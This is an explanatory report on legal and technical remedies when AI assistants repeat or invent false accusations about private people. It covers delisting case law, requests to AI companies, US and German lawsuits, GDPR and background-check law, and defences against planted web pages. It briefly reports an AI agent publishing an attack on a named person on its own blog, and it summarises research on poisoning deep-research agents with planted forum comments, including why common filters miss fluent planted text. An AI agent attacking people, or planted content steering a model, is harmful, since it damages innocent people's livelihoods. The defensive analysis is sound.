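The right to delisting comes from *Google Spain* (C-131/12), a case about a man whose name, when searched, brought up old newspaper notices of a property auction to recover his debts. In 2014, the Court ruled that people can ask search engines to delist results for their name that are "inadequate, irrelevant or no longer relevant, or excessive". The search engine must weigh the person's privacy against the public interest. The newspaper could keep the notices online. The GDPR, which the EU adopted later, contains a similar right to erasure, according to Google's *Right to be forgotten overview*.

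Two judgments from September 2019 clarified how far the right extends. In *GC and Others* (C-136/17), the Court ruled that search engines must delist pages containing sensitive data on request, unless listing them is strictly necessary for the public's freedom of information. It also ruled that if an old report of criminal proceedings stays listed, the search engine must put pages about the current legal position first, so an acquitted person can insist that the acquittal appears above the charge. In *Google v CNIL* (C-507/17), the Court ruled that EU law requires delisting across the EU but not worldwide, so a recruiter in New York may still find the page.

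Neither judgment explains what to do about a false claim, but the Court addressed this in *TU and RE v Google* (C-460/20), which CJEU's *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* (2022) summarises. Two managers of an investment group wanted Google to delist articles they said contained false claims. The publisher had faced public accusations of running negative reports about companies and offering to remove them for money. Google refused, partly because it did not know whether the articles were accurate.

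Under the judgment, the person must show that the page, or a part of it that is not minor, is manifestly inaccurate. They only have to provide evidence that they could reasonably be expected to find, and they do not need a court decision against the publisher. If the evidence is sufficient, the search engine must delist the page. If the inaccuracy is not obvious, the search engine can refuse and does not have to investigate. The person can then turn to a data protection authority or a court, and once the search engine hears of the proceedings, it must warn users about them.

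This standard helps much more with false accusations that include specific details, because the accused person can disprove them, although such details can also make the accusation more convincing. If a page claims that an applicant lost a fraud case in a named court in 2021, she can ask the court to confirm that no such case exists. But if the page claims only that "everyone who worked with her knows she steals", there is nothing to look up.

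*Search engine delisting* (2026), a factsheet from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), lists outdated data, unlawful processing and the person's right to object as possible grounds for delisting, along with inaccuracy. Information about someone who was a child at the time usually warrants delisting. Photographs need a separate assessment, because a thumbnail in the image results appears without the article that explains it.

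### How often requests succeed

Google's *Requests to delist content under European privacy law* covers 1.73 million requests to delist 6.8 million web addresses, made between May 2014 and February 2025. About 91% of requests since 2016 came from adults with no public role. Google had delisted roughly half of the addresses it had finished reviewing. Microsoft's *“Right to be Forgotten” Requests* gives similar rates for Bing, with mostly European requests and a few Russian ones.

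| Search engine and period | Share of addresses delisted |
|---|---|
| Google, May 2014 to May 2019 | 44.5% |
| Google, May 2014 to February 2025 | 51.3% |
| Bing, July to December 2025 | 52% |
| Bing, January to June 2026 | 45% |

The first figure comes from *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten* (Bertram, Bursztein and colleagues, 2019), a study by Google's own staff. Judging by the two Google figures, the company appears to have delisted about 60% of addresses since mid-2019, though the datasets do not match exactly. Rates also vary by country. In the first half of 2026, Bing accepted 56% of addresses from the United Kingdom but 22% from Germany, down from 39% in the previous half-year.

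These figures don't show how often people get false accusations delisted. Google's reviewers label pages by content, such as crime, professional wrongdoing or contact details, but they have no label for claims the requester says are untrue. Delisting rates in the 2019 study ranged from 3% to 100% depending on the content, so the average is a poor guide to any particular case.

A request also takes some work. Google asks for proof of identity, the exact address of each page and the searches that lead to it. Someone in Krolik's position would have to find and list all 21 copies of the insult, do the same for Bing, and start again whenever a new copy appeared.

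### Does delisting reach assistants?

Google's *European privacy requests Search removals FAQs* explains the main gap in delisting. If Google delists an article about John Smith's trip to Paris, the article no longer appears in searches for his name but still appears in a search for "trip to paris". That distinction makes sense when a recruiter types a name into a search box, but an assistant writes its own queries, and some of them may leave out the name. It could search for an employer with the word "fraud", an event the applicant attended, or a nickname it found on another page.

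The more such queries an assistant sends, the less protection delisting offers. If each of *n* nameless queries has an independent chance *q* of returning the page, the chance that at least one does is:

Pr[exposure] = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If a single query has a 5% chance of finding the page, a deep-research agent that sends 20 independent queries has a 64% chance of finding it. Real queries overlap, so the true figure would be lower. Chen and colleagues' profiling agent worked roughly like this deep-research agent.

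Delisting can also fail because of where a search comes from. Google delists pages on its European search sites and hides them from searches made in the country of the person who requested the delisting. An assistant's search may come from a data centre on another continent. OpenAI may pass a user's rough location to its search provider, but that helps only if the provider uses it to apply European delistings.

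Official documents do not settle whether a search delisting also applies to an assistant's answers, even when the same company runs both services. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, some of Gemini's answers are "grounded on Search results". Microsoft (2026) says in a note on Copilot that the assistant's answers centre on high-ranking web content, but does not mention delisting. OpenAI and Perplexity do not appear to have said whether they honour other companies' delistings, either in the search results they receive or in the pages their own crawlers collect.

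There is a reasonable argument that AI assistants should have to honour delisting requests. In *Google Spain*, the Court was concerned that searching for a person's name gives anyone a more or less detailed profile of that person. An assistant's answer to a question about an applicant gives a more complete profile than a list of links does. The Court does not seem to have ruled on this yet, and nobody seems to have published a test in which people with delisted pages ask each assistant about themselves.

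### Asking the company behind the assistant

A person can also ask the assistant's maker to stop it from repeating the claim. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* has the most detailed instructions. Google explains its procedure in the Gemini notice, and Perplexity and Anthropic have help pages on privacy requests. Microsoft's clearest route is for search results, through the form in *Submitting privacy-related requests to block results in the EU*.

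| Company | How to ask | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A form on its privacy portal, open to people without an account | Cannot investigate disputed facts |
| Google (Gemini) | A Help Centre form, or "Report legal issue" below an answer | The right to a correction depends on local law |
| Microsoft | The European form for Bing, or feedback for Copilot | The form covers searches on a name |
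| Perplexity | A data privacy form | May keep information about scams, malpractice or convictions |
| Anthropic | A message with details such as the prompt and a screenshot | Cannot easily trace training data to one person |

These procedures work best for someone who has seen the answer. OpenAI asks for links to chats that contain the information, and Anthropic asks for details of the response. An applicant may never see the answer a recruiter got, and most recruiters have no reason to share the chat.

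The applicant also has to prove the claim wrong. OpenAI judges accuracy from the evidence in the request and gives particular weight to authoritative sources such as court decisions. This standard is close to the one in *TU and RE*, and both work poorly when an accusation is too vague to disprove.

The public-interest exceptions could be an even greater obstacle to removal. OpenAI considers whether information helps users assess someone's "professional services and expertise", and Perplexity may refuse to remove information about financial scams. A false claim that an accountant defrauded clients falls within these exceptions because it looks just like a true warning. None of these companies appears to publish figures on how many requests it grants.

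A successful request to one company does not remove the content anywhere else. OpenAI warns that removing information from ChatGPT's answers does not remove it from websites or search engines. The applicant would have to repeat the request for every assistant a recruiter might use, including any that launch later.

### Removal and demotion in the United States

The United States has no general right to be forgotten, according to a customer guide from the hosting company IONOS. Google removes some kinds of personal content worldwide under its own policies, including contact details, identity numbers, financial information and explicit images. A page that makes a false accusation qualifies only if it also contains content those policies cover. Outside Europe, Microsoft limits removals from Bing to "a narrow set of circumstances".

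Google has a separate policy for sites that charge people to remove content about themselves, which include many complaint sites. Someone named on such a site can ask Google to remove the page from its results without paying the site. If Google receives many such requests about a site, it may also demote the site's other pages. In June 2021, after Krolik and Hill's investigation, Google told the New York Times that it planned to push slander sites down the results for people's names and had created a category of "known victims". When someone reports an attack on a site that charges for removal, Google automatically suppresses similar content in searches for that person's name.

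Google's policy could save victims from reporting every copy, an advantage over European delisting, but nobody outside Google seems to have measured how well it works. It also depends on whether the site charges for removal. MJ Rathbun's blog did not, and neither does a large forum, so the policy probably wouldn't cover what an agent publishes on either.

Demotion also does little for people with few other pages. If a search finds three genuine pages and one accusation, moving the accusation to the bottom puts it in fourth place, where an assistant that opens five results will still read it. For someone with 300 genuine pages, the same demotion could put it too far down for the assistant to open.

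The person can also seek a court order against whoever posted the claim, since Google sometimes delists pages in response to orders against third parties. In one Australian example, a law firm submitted 15 copyright orders covering 104 web addresses, and Google delisted 79 of them. But getting an order against an anonymous poster takes time and money, and if an AI agent posted the claim, its operator may be impossible to find.

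### When removal hides the truth

Some people who ask for removal want to hide something true. Bertram and colleagues found that 17% of delistings concerned the requester's legal history, including crimes and other wrongdoing. Many of these matters may have been old or minor, and a delisting does not show that anything improper happened. But a tenant deciding whether to trust a landlord might have wanted to know about them.

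Google refuses some of these requests. In one example it published, it kept four news articles about a person with a seven-year sentence for sexual abuse, citing the severity of the crime. In the 2019 study, a disproportionate 16% of requests came from just 1,000 requesters, many of them law firms and reputation businesses. That is not evidence of abuse by itself, since a falsely accused person may also hire a lawyer.

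Publishers have little chance to object. Google's notices to them used to identify the delisted pages, but Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Removed Details From Right To Be Forgotten EU Takedown Notices* (2024) reports that the notices no longer give the addresses. This protects the requester, because a publisher who knew the address could write a new article about the request. But a journalist may not find out that an accurate report has disappeared from searches.

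Some reputation firms have lied to get accurate reporting removed. In 2023, journalists working with the organisation Forbidden Stories reported that the Spanish firm Eliminalia had used false copyright complaints for its clients. In this kind of scheme, someone copies a genuine article to another site, gives the copy an earlier date and accuses the original publisher of plagiarism. The firm also reportedly sent publishers misleading demands that cited European privacy law. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh has documented forged court orders that people submitted to Google for the same purpose.

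False copyright complaints are attractive to people who want to hide accurate pages, because they can hide a page more thoroughly than a privacy request. A successful privacy request, which an honest victim of a false page might file, hides the page only in searches on the person's name. When Google accepts a copyright notice, it removes the address from its search results altogether. Google checks each notice for completeness and other problems, but it receives far too many to investigate who wrote each article, so a false complaint can succeed.

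A company that cannot investigate removal requests will either hide some true accusations or leave some false ones in place. If 1,000 people ask for the removal of fraud accusations, 700 of the accusations might be false. If the company grants every request, it will hide 300 true warnings. If it demands proof and only 200 of the falsely accused can provide it, 500 false accusations will stay in place. Stricter rules protect true warnings, but they mainly harm people who cannot prove that something never happened.

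The duty in *TU and RE* to warn users about pending proceedings offers a compromise. An assistant could report a claim and add that the applicant disputes it in court, so recruiters would still learn of the claim if it were true. But a recruiter with several good candidates might still choose someone else. A warning is therefore useful temporarily, but it is a poor substitute for removing a claim that is clearly false.

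### Should the victim have to publish more?

Reputation firms often recommend counter-publishing, which means putting accurate pages online to compete with the false one. Jones (2026), in *How to fix what ChatGPT and Gemini say about you*, summarizes this as "Fix those sources, and you fix the answer." The article promotes a reputation firm, so it is better evidence of what these firms sell than of what works. It also notes that ChatGPT cites Wikipedia heavily, but that is little help to a private person because Wikipedia generally does not accept articles about people without press coverage.

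Counter-publishing needs nobody's permission, works in countries without a right to delisting, and can reach every assistant at once. A few accurate pages may help even an applicant nobody has attacked, because raters in Baker and colleagues' experiment gave lower scores to candidates with no visible social media account.

An attacker needs only one post, but the victim may need dozens of pages on sites that search engines visit to counter it. People with money can arrange this most easily, and they can use the same method to bury accurate reports.

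Counter-publishing also reduces people's privacy. Each new page gives a profiling agent more facts to collect, and someone hiding from a violent former partner may have good reason to keep almost nothing online. Others may not want a public profile. Requiring them to create one would let the attacker decide how much they have to share.

For someone willing to publish information about themselves, the most practical option is probably a short page on a site that search engines index well, with facts a recruiter can check, such as qualifications and past employers. The page doesn't need to mention the accusation, and leaving it out avoids creating another link between the accusation and the person's name. But a company that receives good evidence that a claim is false should remove it even if the victim has published nothing.

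## Who is legally responsible for a false answer?

An applicant who loses a job over a false accusation in an AI answer may want compensation, or at least a court order that stops the assistant from repeating it. Whom she can sue depends partly on where the accusation came from. If the model invented it, the company behind the assistant is the obvious defendant. If the model took it from a planted page, the company can argue that it only passed on someone else's accusation.

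Most court decisions so far concern claims that an AI assistant invented, including answers that attributed one company's bad record to another. These decisions are a much less certain guide to cases where an assistant repeats a planted claim.

### The possible defendants

| Defendant | Likely basis for a claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever published the page | Defamation | Often anonymous or abroad |
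| The operator of an AI agent that published it | Defamation | Finding the operator and proving fault |
| The assistant's provider | Defamation, or data protection law in Europe | Fault, disclaimers and, in the US, possibly Section 230 |
| The employer or landlord who relied on the answer | Background-check or data protection law | A mistaken rejection is not normally unlawful in itself |

Someone who orders an agent to publish an accusation is responsible for it much as if they had typed it themselves. The law is less clear when nobody gave the order, which is what the anonymous operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh says happened. Nobody can sue the agent, because software is not a legal person. A US court would probably ask whether the operator took reasonable care, and it looks careless to tell an agent to publish often and then not read what it writes. No court seems to have decided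 such a case.

The closest rulings concern companies' own chatbots. A chatbot on the website of a German cosmetic surgery clinic described the clinic's two managing directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title neither held. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), the Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party, and a Canadian decision from 2024 supports the same conclusion. The court ordered the clinic to stop, though Eckert's *Liability for AI* (2026) notes that the ruling is not yet final. An agent that writes a blog under its own name is less closely tied to its operator than a clinic's chatbot is to the clinic, but the ruling suggests that blaming the software will be a weak defence in Germany.

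### What a plaintiff must prove in the United States

Four lawsuits show how far US courts have got with false answers.

| Case | What the plaintiff says happened | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | ChatGPT added an invented embezzlement allegation to its summary of a lawsuit | Judgment for OpenAI, May 2025 |
| Wolf River v. Google | An AI Overview reported a state lawsuit against a solar company that did not exist | Returned to a state court, January 2026 |
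| Starbuck v. Google | Google's chatbots accused an activist of serious crimes and cited invented sources | Judge refused to dismiss it, July 2026 |
| Keene v. Google | AI Overviews described an author and former FBI operative as a prisoner serving a life sentence | Part of the case may proceed, September 2026; amended complaint, October 2026 |

Only Walters has ended in a decision based on evidence. The Wolf River ruling was procedural, because Google had tried to move the case to a federal court too late. MEGA News (2026), in *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？*, reviewed five disputes, not including Keene's, and found that none had led to an award of damages by 15 November 2026. Meta had settled an earlier suit by Starbuck for an undisclosed sum, and an Australian mayor had dropped his plan to sue OpenAI, mainly because of the cost. MEGA News is a Taiwanese outlet that also sells reputation advice, but it relies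 largely on court documents and named news reports.

Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT made a false accusation against him when a journalist asked it to summarise a legal complaint. A Georgia court ruled against him for three reasons. First, the journalist did not believe the accusation, and a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken it as fact. Second, Walters could not show that OpenAI had been negligent. Third, he could not show that the answer had harmed him.

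A rejected applicant might do better on the first and third points. A recruiter who knows nothing about her has less reason to disbelieve the answer, and losing a job opportunity is a clear harm. But she would have to prove that the answer caused her rejection, and recruiters seldom explain their decisions.

Starbuck faced a lower bar because the ruling came before either side had to produce evidence. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) assumed that Starbuck's allegations were true and asked only whether he could possibly win. Google argued that Starbuck had not properly alleged that anyone else received the statements, that Google was at fault, or that he was harmed. Adams rejected all three arguments.

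On the first point, Starbuck described two people who had approached him about false answers. He also relied on a claim by Google's own AI that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he could not call the AI unreliable and then rely on what it said. Adams accepted the allegation for now, because nobody had yet shown what the AI could track. The AI's claim seems weak evidence, since chatbots do not normally see their makers' usage records and it could easily have invented the number too. An ordinary applicant would probably need a recruiter willing to say what they read.

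The two courts also treated readers' beliefs differently. In Delaware, where Starbuck sued, a plaintiff does not have to prove that anyone believed the statement, only that a reader would understand it as damaging. That would help an applicant whose recruiter doubted the accusation but chose someone else to be safe.

### Do disclaimers protect the company?

Google has argued that its warnings about AI mistakes should defeat these claims. According to a Mealey's report, *Google* (2026), the company told the federal judge in Illinois hearing Keene's case that ordinary users would not believe AI Overviews convey facts, because of the disclaimers. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that the judge let part of the case continue because the parties disagree about whether a disclaimer appeared. Adams also declined to consider Google's disclaimers at this stage,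 because nobody had shown which warning each reader saw.

In Walters, the disclaimers helped OpenAI, but only after an expert had testified about them and Walters had offered no rebuttal. A disclaimer is therefore a possible defence in the US, though the company has to show what the reader saw. In experiments on other kinds of advice, general warnings did little to change how people used the advice, which weakens the argument that readers don't take AI answers seriously.

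A warning about AI mistakes is also poorly suited to planted claims, because the AI may have accurately summarised a page that contains the false claim.

### Why telling the company matters

Both Starbuck and Keene are suing as public figures, so they must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Private individuals usually have less to prove. Tennessee law, as Adams summarises it, allows a claim if the defendant was negligent in failing to find out whether a statement was true.

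Even negligence is hard to prove when a model invents something for one user. No employee wrote or read the answer, and in Walters the plaintiff had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this answer would probably be false. Negligence becomes easier to prove once somebody tells the company about the problem.

Starbuck says Google's legal department received letters from him dated 31 July and 12 August 2025. The 22 statements he is suing over all came later, between 14 August and 17 October. Keene says that he complained in May 2025, that Google apologised privately, and that AI Overviews still contained false statements about him in September 2026. Neither man has proved his case yet.

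Starbuck will eventually have to show that the people responsible for the AI's answers acted with actual malice, and it is unclear who those people are. Google argued that a letter to its lawyers was not enough. Adams replied that a team creates and manages such a tool, and that the legal department might turn out to be part of that team.

The judge did not know what Starbuck's letters contained, because neither side had given the court a copy. An applicant who wants to rely on such a letter later should quote the false answer exactly, name the assistant, give the date and attach any evidence she has.

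The letter is less effective against a planted claim. If the model invented a lawsuit, the company can search for it and find nothing. If an anonymous post accuses the applicant of stealing from a former employer, the company has only her word against the poster's, and ignoring a bare denial may not be negligent. A statement from the former employer supporting her would make ignoring the letter much harder to defend.

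Adams found that humiliation or emotional distress can be enough to show harm, even in Tennessee, where courts do not presume that a false statement causes damage. Businesses tend to rely on lost sales instead. Wolf River put its damage for 2024 at $24.7 million, according to MEGA News.

### Section 230 and repeated claims

Under Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, a court cannot treat an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The law usually protects a complaint site from lawsuits over its users' posts and a search engine from lawsuits over the pages it lists. It does not protect a company from lawsuits over content that the company helped to create or develop.

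There is a strong argument that Section 230 doesn't protect invented claims. Spill's *Large Libel Models* argues that Congress wanted to protect companies that pass on other people's messages, not companies that create new ones. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh discusses why Section 230 offers no protection for AI-generated content. Google did not raise Section 230 in its motion against Starbuck, but that doesn't settle the issue, since a company can have tactical reasons to leave out an argument.

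A planted claim is different because a third party did express it. Courts often ask whether a service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. No US court seems to have applied that test to an assistant that repeats a planted accusation, so the right-hand column of this table is a guess.

| How the answer uses an anonymous post accusing the applicant of theft | Company's case for immunity |
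|---|---|
| Quotes the post, attributes it and links to it | Strong, because this resembles a search result |
| Paraphrases it accurately and attributes it | Fairly strong, though the wording is new |
| States as a fact that she is a thief | Weaker, because the answer removes the sign that this is one person's allegation |
| Describes "a pattern of theft" | Weakest, because the post mentions no pattern |

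One early ruling suggests that some courts may read the immunity narrowly. In *Bouck*, a judge let claims against a social media platform proceed on the theory that its generative AI tools could make it a "creator" of unlawful content. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) stresses that the judge made no factual findings and that the decision does not bind other courts. The case concerned advertising, but if using AI to produce an advertisement can make a platform a creator, using AI to rewrite a forum post as a profile of an applicant might too.

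In Zeran v. America Online, the leading early case on Section 230, a federal appeals court held that a service keeps its immunity even after somebody reports a defamatory post. If that immunity covers claims an AI assistant repeats from a web page, Google or OpenAI could lawfully keep repeating a planted claim after an applicant sent them conclusive proof that it was false. She might then be able to sue only whoever wrote the page for defamation, and if that person is anonymous, she may have nobody she can realistically sue.

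### Whose statement is it in Germany?

German courts distinguish between someone who violates another's rights directly and someone who only contributes to the violation. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that the courts have long treated ordinary search engines as contributors, so a search engine becomes liable only after somebody reports an obvious violation. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich treated Google as a direct violator for its AI Overviews (LG München I, 2026).

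The case began with a search for the name of a publishing business together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview's answer was that yes, there were signs of scams, and it linked the business to unrelated companies. Its main source, a law firm's warning about those companies, did not mention the publisher.

The publisher and a related company complained to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints at that address and sent them to an online form, which they filled in. A search eight days later still produced much the same text. The overview later changed to include a warning not to confuse the publisher with the other companies. The court issued an injunction anyway, because Google had made no binding promise and its algorithms might produce the claims again. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

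PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* translates the central finding as that the overview is Google's "own content attributable to it". The judges gave several reasons:

- The overview used its own words and structure, opened by agreeing with the user's suspicion, and made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages.
- Google can check an overview by comparing it with its sources, whereas it cannot investigate every page on the web.
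- People need search results to use the internet, but they do not need AI summaries on top of them.
- If Google were not responsible for a claim that only the overview makes, the victim would have nobody to sue.

Google argued that users know they have to check AI answers. The judges replied that the chance to check a statement does not normally excuse whoever made it. They added that the overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to open all the links anyway.

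Two of these reasons lose their force when the claim comes from a planted page. Comparing the overview with its sources would reveal no error, and the victim could, at least in theory, sue whoever wrote the page. Another part of the judgment is much closer to the planted case. Four of the claims, including one that the publisher kept demanding money from customers who had already paid, may have come from anonymous reviews. Because the claims were damaging, the court required Google to show that they were true, and held that reviews by unknown users did not show this. It also held that Google had made the claims its own by rewording them.

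This reasoning would help private individuals considerably if other courts followed it. To get a page delisted, a person must show that the page is manifestly inaccurate. Under the Munich approach, the company would instead have to show that the accusation is true. The company might then drop every accusation it can't prove, including many true ones.

The court granted some of the publishers' requests but refused to ban a claim that the publisher sold subscriptions by dubious means, because neither overview contained those words and readers would have had to draw the conclusion themselves. An assistant that only hints that an applicant is untrustworthy might therefore escape liability.

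The judgment granted only a temporary injunction, not damages. The judges also left open whether a company must check an answer before anyone complains, because the publishers in this case had already complained.

### Other German rulings

The Hamburg regional court ruled similarly in September 2025. The chatbot Grok had falsely posted on X that the campaign group Campact received state funding. According to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)*, the court banned Grok's maker, xAI, from spreading the claim through Grok's account. The same month, a Frankfurt court accepted in principle that a company could be liable for an AI overview under competition law. Vetrugno sees these rulings and the one from Hamm as converging, although they rest on different laws. Germany's Federal Court of Justice may settle some of these issues, since the Hamm court allowed an appeal.

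However, on 1 June 2026, four days after the Munich judgment, LG Berlin II (2026) rejected a perfume company's complaint about AI answers that listed cheaper imitations of its products. The court found that the search company did not control what was in the answers and merely provided the technical means to present other people's content.

The two courts applied different tests. The perfume company relied on trade mark law, under which a defendant must use the mark in its own commercial communication. Defamation law has no such requirement, so the Berlin ruling does not directly contradict the Munich one. But the answers in Berlin accurately summarised what other websites said, while the Munich overviews contained connections that no website had made. A provider that accurately repeats a planted accusation will probably argue that its case resembles the Berlin one. The applicant can reply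 that the Munich court held Google responsible even for claims that may have come from reviews.

### False answers as inaccurate data

Besides defamation law, Europeans can use the GDPR, which requires companies to keep personal data accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected. An applicant can use it, but the Munich publishers could not because it protects only individuals.

The Vienna privacy group noyb has tested this route with complaints to regulators. In April 2024, it complained in Austria that ChatGPT kept giving the wrong date of birth for a public figure. OpenAI had said it could block information about the person but could not correct it. In March 2025, noyb complained in Norway on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a man with no public profile. ChatGPT had falsely described him as a convicted murderer and mixed the false claim with true details about his family and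 home town. Someone who knew him could easily have taken the true details as evidence that he was a murderer.

ChatGPT later gained web search and stopped giving that answer about Holmen. noyb argued that the false information could still be inside the model, and asked the regulator to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the information. noyb also argued that a disclaimer does not excuse a company from the duty of accuracy.

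Both complaints concern errors that a model made by itself. The duty of accuracy applies whether a model invents a false claim or copies it, so in principle it also covers planted claims. But a provider could argue that the statement "an anonymous post accuses her of theft" is accurate because the post exists. It could also invoke the public's right to information, as search engines do when they refuse to delist a page.

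A regulator can fine a company and order it to change its practices, but the fine does not go to the victim. A victim who wants compensation has to go to court and show that the violation caused them harm.

### When an AI answer counts as a background check

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) gives applicants rights against false reports without making them prove defamation. It applies when two conditions are met:

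- The information bears on something like a person's character, general reputation or way of life, and somebody uses it, or expects to use it, to decide on a job, a tenancy, credit or insurance.
- It comes from a "consumer reporting agency", a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people, normally for a fee, in order to supply such reports to others.

An assistant's profile of an applicant easily satisfies the first condition when a recruiter uses it to make a hiring decision. If it also satisfied the second, several duties would follow:

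| Stage | Duty |
|---|---|
| Before the check | The employer tells the applicant in writing and gets written permission |
| During the check | The agency follows reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy" |
| Before a rejection based on the report | The employer gives the applicant a copy and a summary of their rights |
| After the rejection | The employer names the agency and explains the right to dispute the report |
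| After a dispute | The agency investigates, usually within 30 days, and corrects or deletes what it cannot verify |

These duties would solve much of the problem of undetected errors. The applicant would see the accusation in writing and have a chance to dispute it before losing the job. An unverifiable anonymous post would have to come out of the report. Landlords have fewer duties, but they too must tell a tenant when a report contributed to a refusal.

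The second condition may exclude general assistants from the law. OpenAI and Google assemble information to answer all kinds of questions, so they can argue that their purpose is not to supply reports for hiring decisions. A recruiter who pays $20 for a subscription is buying a writing and research tool as much as information about applicants.

However, a company cannot avoid the law just by declaring that it doesn't apply. The people-search site Spokeo told users not to use its profiles for hiring but had marketed them to recruiters. In 2012, it paid $800,000 to settle Federal Trade Commission charges that it had acted as a consumer reporting agency. How a company advertises its assistant could therefore matter more than its terms of use. A product that searches the web and scores candidates for employers is much more likely to qualify as a consumer reporting agency than a chatbot that a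 recruiter happens to use.

Eightfold AI sells specialised screening software that helps employers rank applicants. In January 2026, two job seekers sued the company in California under the FCRA and state law. They allege that it compiles profiles from sources beyond their applications, scores candidates from 0 to 5, and gives them no chance to see or dispute the result. Eightfold has denied that it scrapes social media. If the job seekers won, applicants would have stronger rights against such tools, but OpenAI could still argue that ChatGPT has a different purpose.

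The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has become less helpful to applicants. In October 2024, it stated in guidance that background dossiers and algorithmic scores used for hiring can fall under the FCRA. It withdrew the guidance in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. The withdrawal did not change the law, and private individuals can still sue, but courts now have to interpret the FCRA without that guidance.

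### European rules on AI in hiring

In the European Union, an employer has duties under the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, even if it only asks a chatbot about an applicant. If it collects information about the applicant from elsewhere, it must generally tell the applicant, normally within a month, and name the source. The applicant can also ask for a copy of the data. A person who looks up a romantic date is exempt because the law does not cover purely personal activities.

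The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they significantly affect someone. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The same reasoning could apply to the recruiter in the earlier example, who uses software to rank 200 applicants and looks only at the top ten, because the software has in effect rejected the other 190. An employer may still use such a system in some circumstances, but applicants can then usually demand that a human review the result.

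The EU's AI Act adds rules for "high-risk" systems, including those intended to filter job applications or evaluate candidates. Providers must manage risks and test for accuracy, and employers must assign trained people to oversee the system and tell applicants that they are using it. An applicant who suffers a significant adverse effect can ask for an explanation of the system's role. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. An applicant who wants to rely on them would need to check which date applies.

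Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on the purpose its provider intends. This leaves the same gap for general assistants as in the United States, because ChatGPT, for example, is not specifically intended for hiring. A company that turns a general model into a hiring tool can take on a provider's duties, but it is unclear whether a recruiter who types a single question about an applicant has done that. Until a court or regulator decides, the applicant's clearest rights come from the GDPR, and she can use them only if the employer tells her about the search or she thinks to ask.

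## Which technical safeguards work, and what do they cost?

Legal remedies come after an assistant has repeated a false claim, and often only if the applicant hears about it. The companies that run assistants can act earlier by keeping a planted page away from the model, making the model less likely to rely on it, or restricting what the model says about private people.

Researchers have tested most of these safeguards on general-knowledge questions or on recommendations of invented products. The one test below that involved damaging claims about private people did not use planted pages.

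### Blocking sites that anyone can edit

The simplest safeguard is to ignore forums, wikis and other user-generated content. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech tried this on Co-STORM, one of the deep-research agents they had attacked with planted comments. They blocked eight such sites and compared the agent's reports on their 176 questions with and without the block.

| Average per question | All sites allowed | Eight sites blocked |
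|---|---|---|
| Different pages retrieved | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| Citations in the final report | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.30 | 4.26 |
| Diversity of sources (higher is more varied) | 0.604 | 0.585 |

Blocking a site stops any attack that depends on it, because the planted text never reaches the model. The researchers did not rerun the attack to confirm this. They state in the abstract that blocking also degrades the reports, but the loss they measured was small. Zhang and colleagues caution that the quality score, which a language model assigned, mostly reflects how well the agent writes. It could miss the loss of first-hand accounts from forums. The agent didn't look for replacements for the blocked sources, so its reports drew on fewer sources.

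An attacker can get around a blocklist by publishing on a site that isn't on it. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh used its own blog, and new complaint sites can appear faster than anyone can block them. A company could instead allow only approved sites, such as those of newspapers, courts and large employers. That would keep out most planted pages, but it would also exclude the applicant's own website and nearly every warning from a former tenant or colleague.

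### Screening the text of each page

A less drastic option is to check each retrieved text and discard only the suspicious ones. Zhang and colleagues calculated how many extra model calls this would take if a language model did the checking. Screening only user-generated content would add 1.4 to 5.3 calls per question, depending on the agent, or 7–11% more than it already makes. Screening every page would add 33–61%. They did not measure how many planted texts such a screen would catch. A plain accusation contains neither advertising nor hidden commands, so a screen that looks for those would miss it.

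A small program trained to detect planted posts would cost less per page. But training it would require a large set of posts already labeled as planted or honest, and no such set exists yet. Attackers could also change their methods faster than the program's makers could retrain it.

The researchers tested three statistical methods that need little computing power and measure how predictable a text is to a language model. Some older attacks used garbled, unpredictable text, so a common defence discards text that is hard to predict. Zhang and colleagues compared 300 forum snippets containing planted text with 300 unaltered ones and found that the planted text, which was fluent, made the snippets more predictable. The usual filter would therefore have discarded unaltered snippets and kept the ones with planted text.

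Reversing the filter helps only a little. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, the three methods scored between 0.615 and 0.675. If the best method's scores follow bell curves with the averages and spreads given in the paper, a filter that caught half the planted snippets would also discard about 31% of the genuine ones.

### Does it help to know that a model wrote the page?

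One of those three methods, Binoculars, detects AI-written text. These snippets were ordinary posts with a short addition, so its poor result doesn't show that it would fail on a whole page written by a model.

Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* that testers tried to make Apertus 1.5, an open Swiss model, write fake biographies, social media posts and short articles that free online detectors would miss. They failed in all the less widely spoken languages they tried. The report gives no figures, and detectors that catch text from one medium-sized model may miss text from a stronger one.

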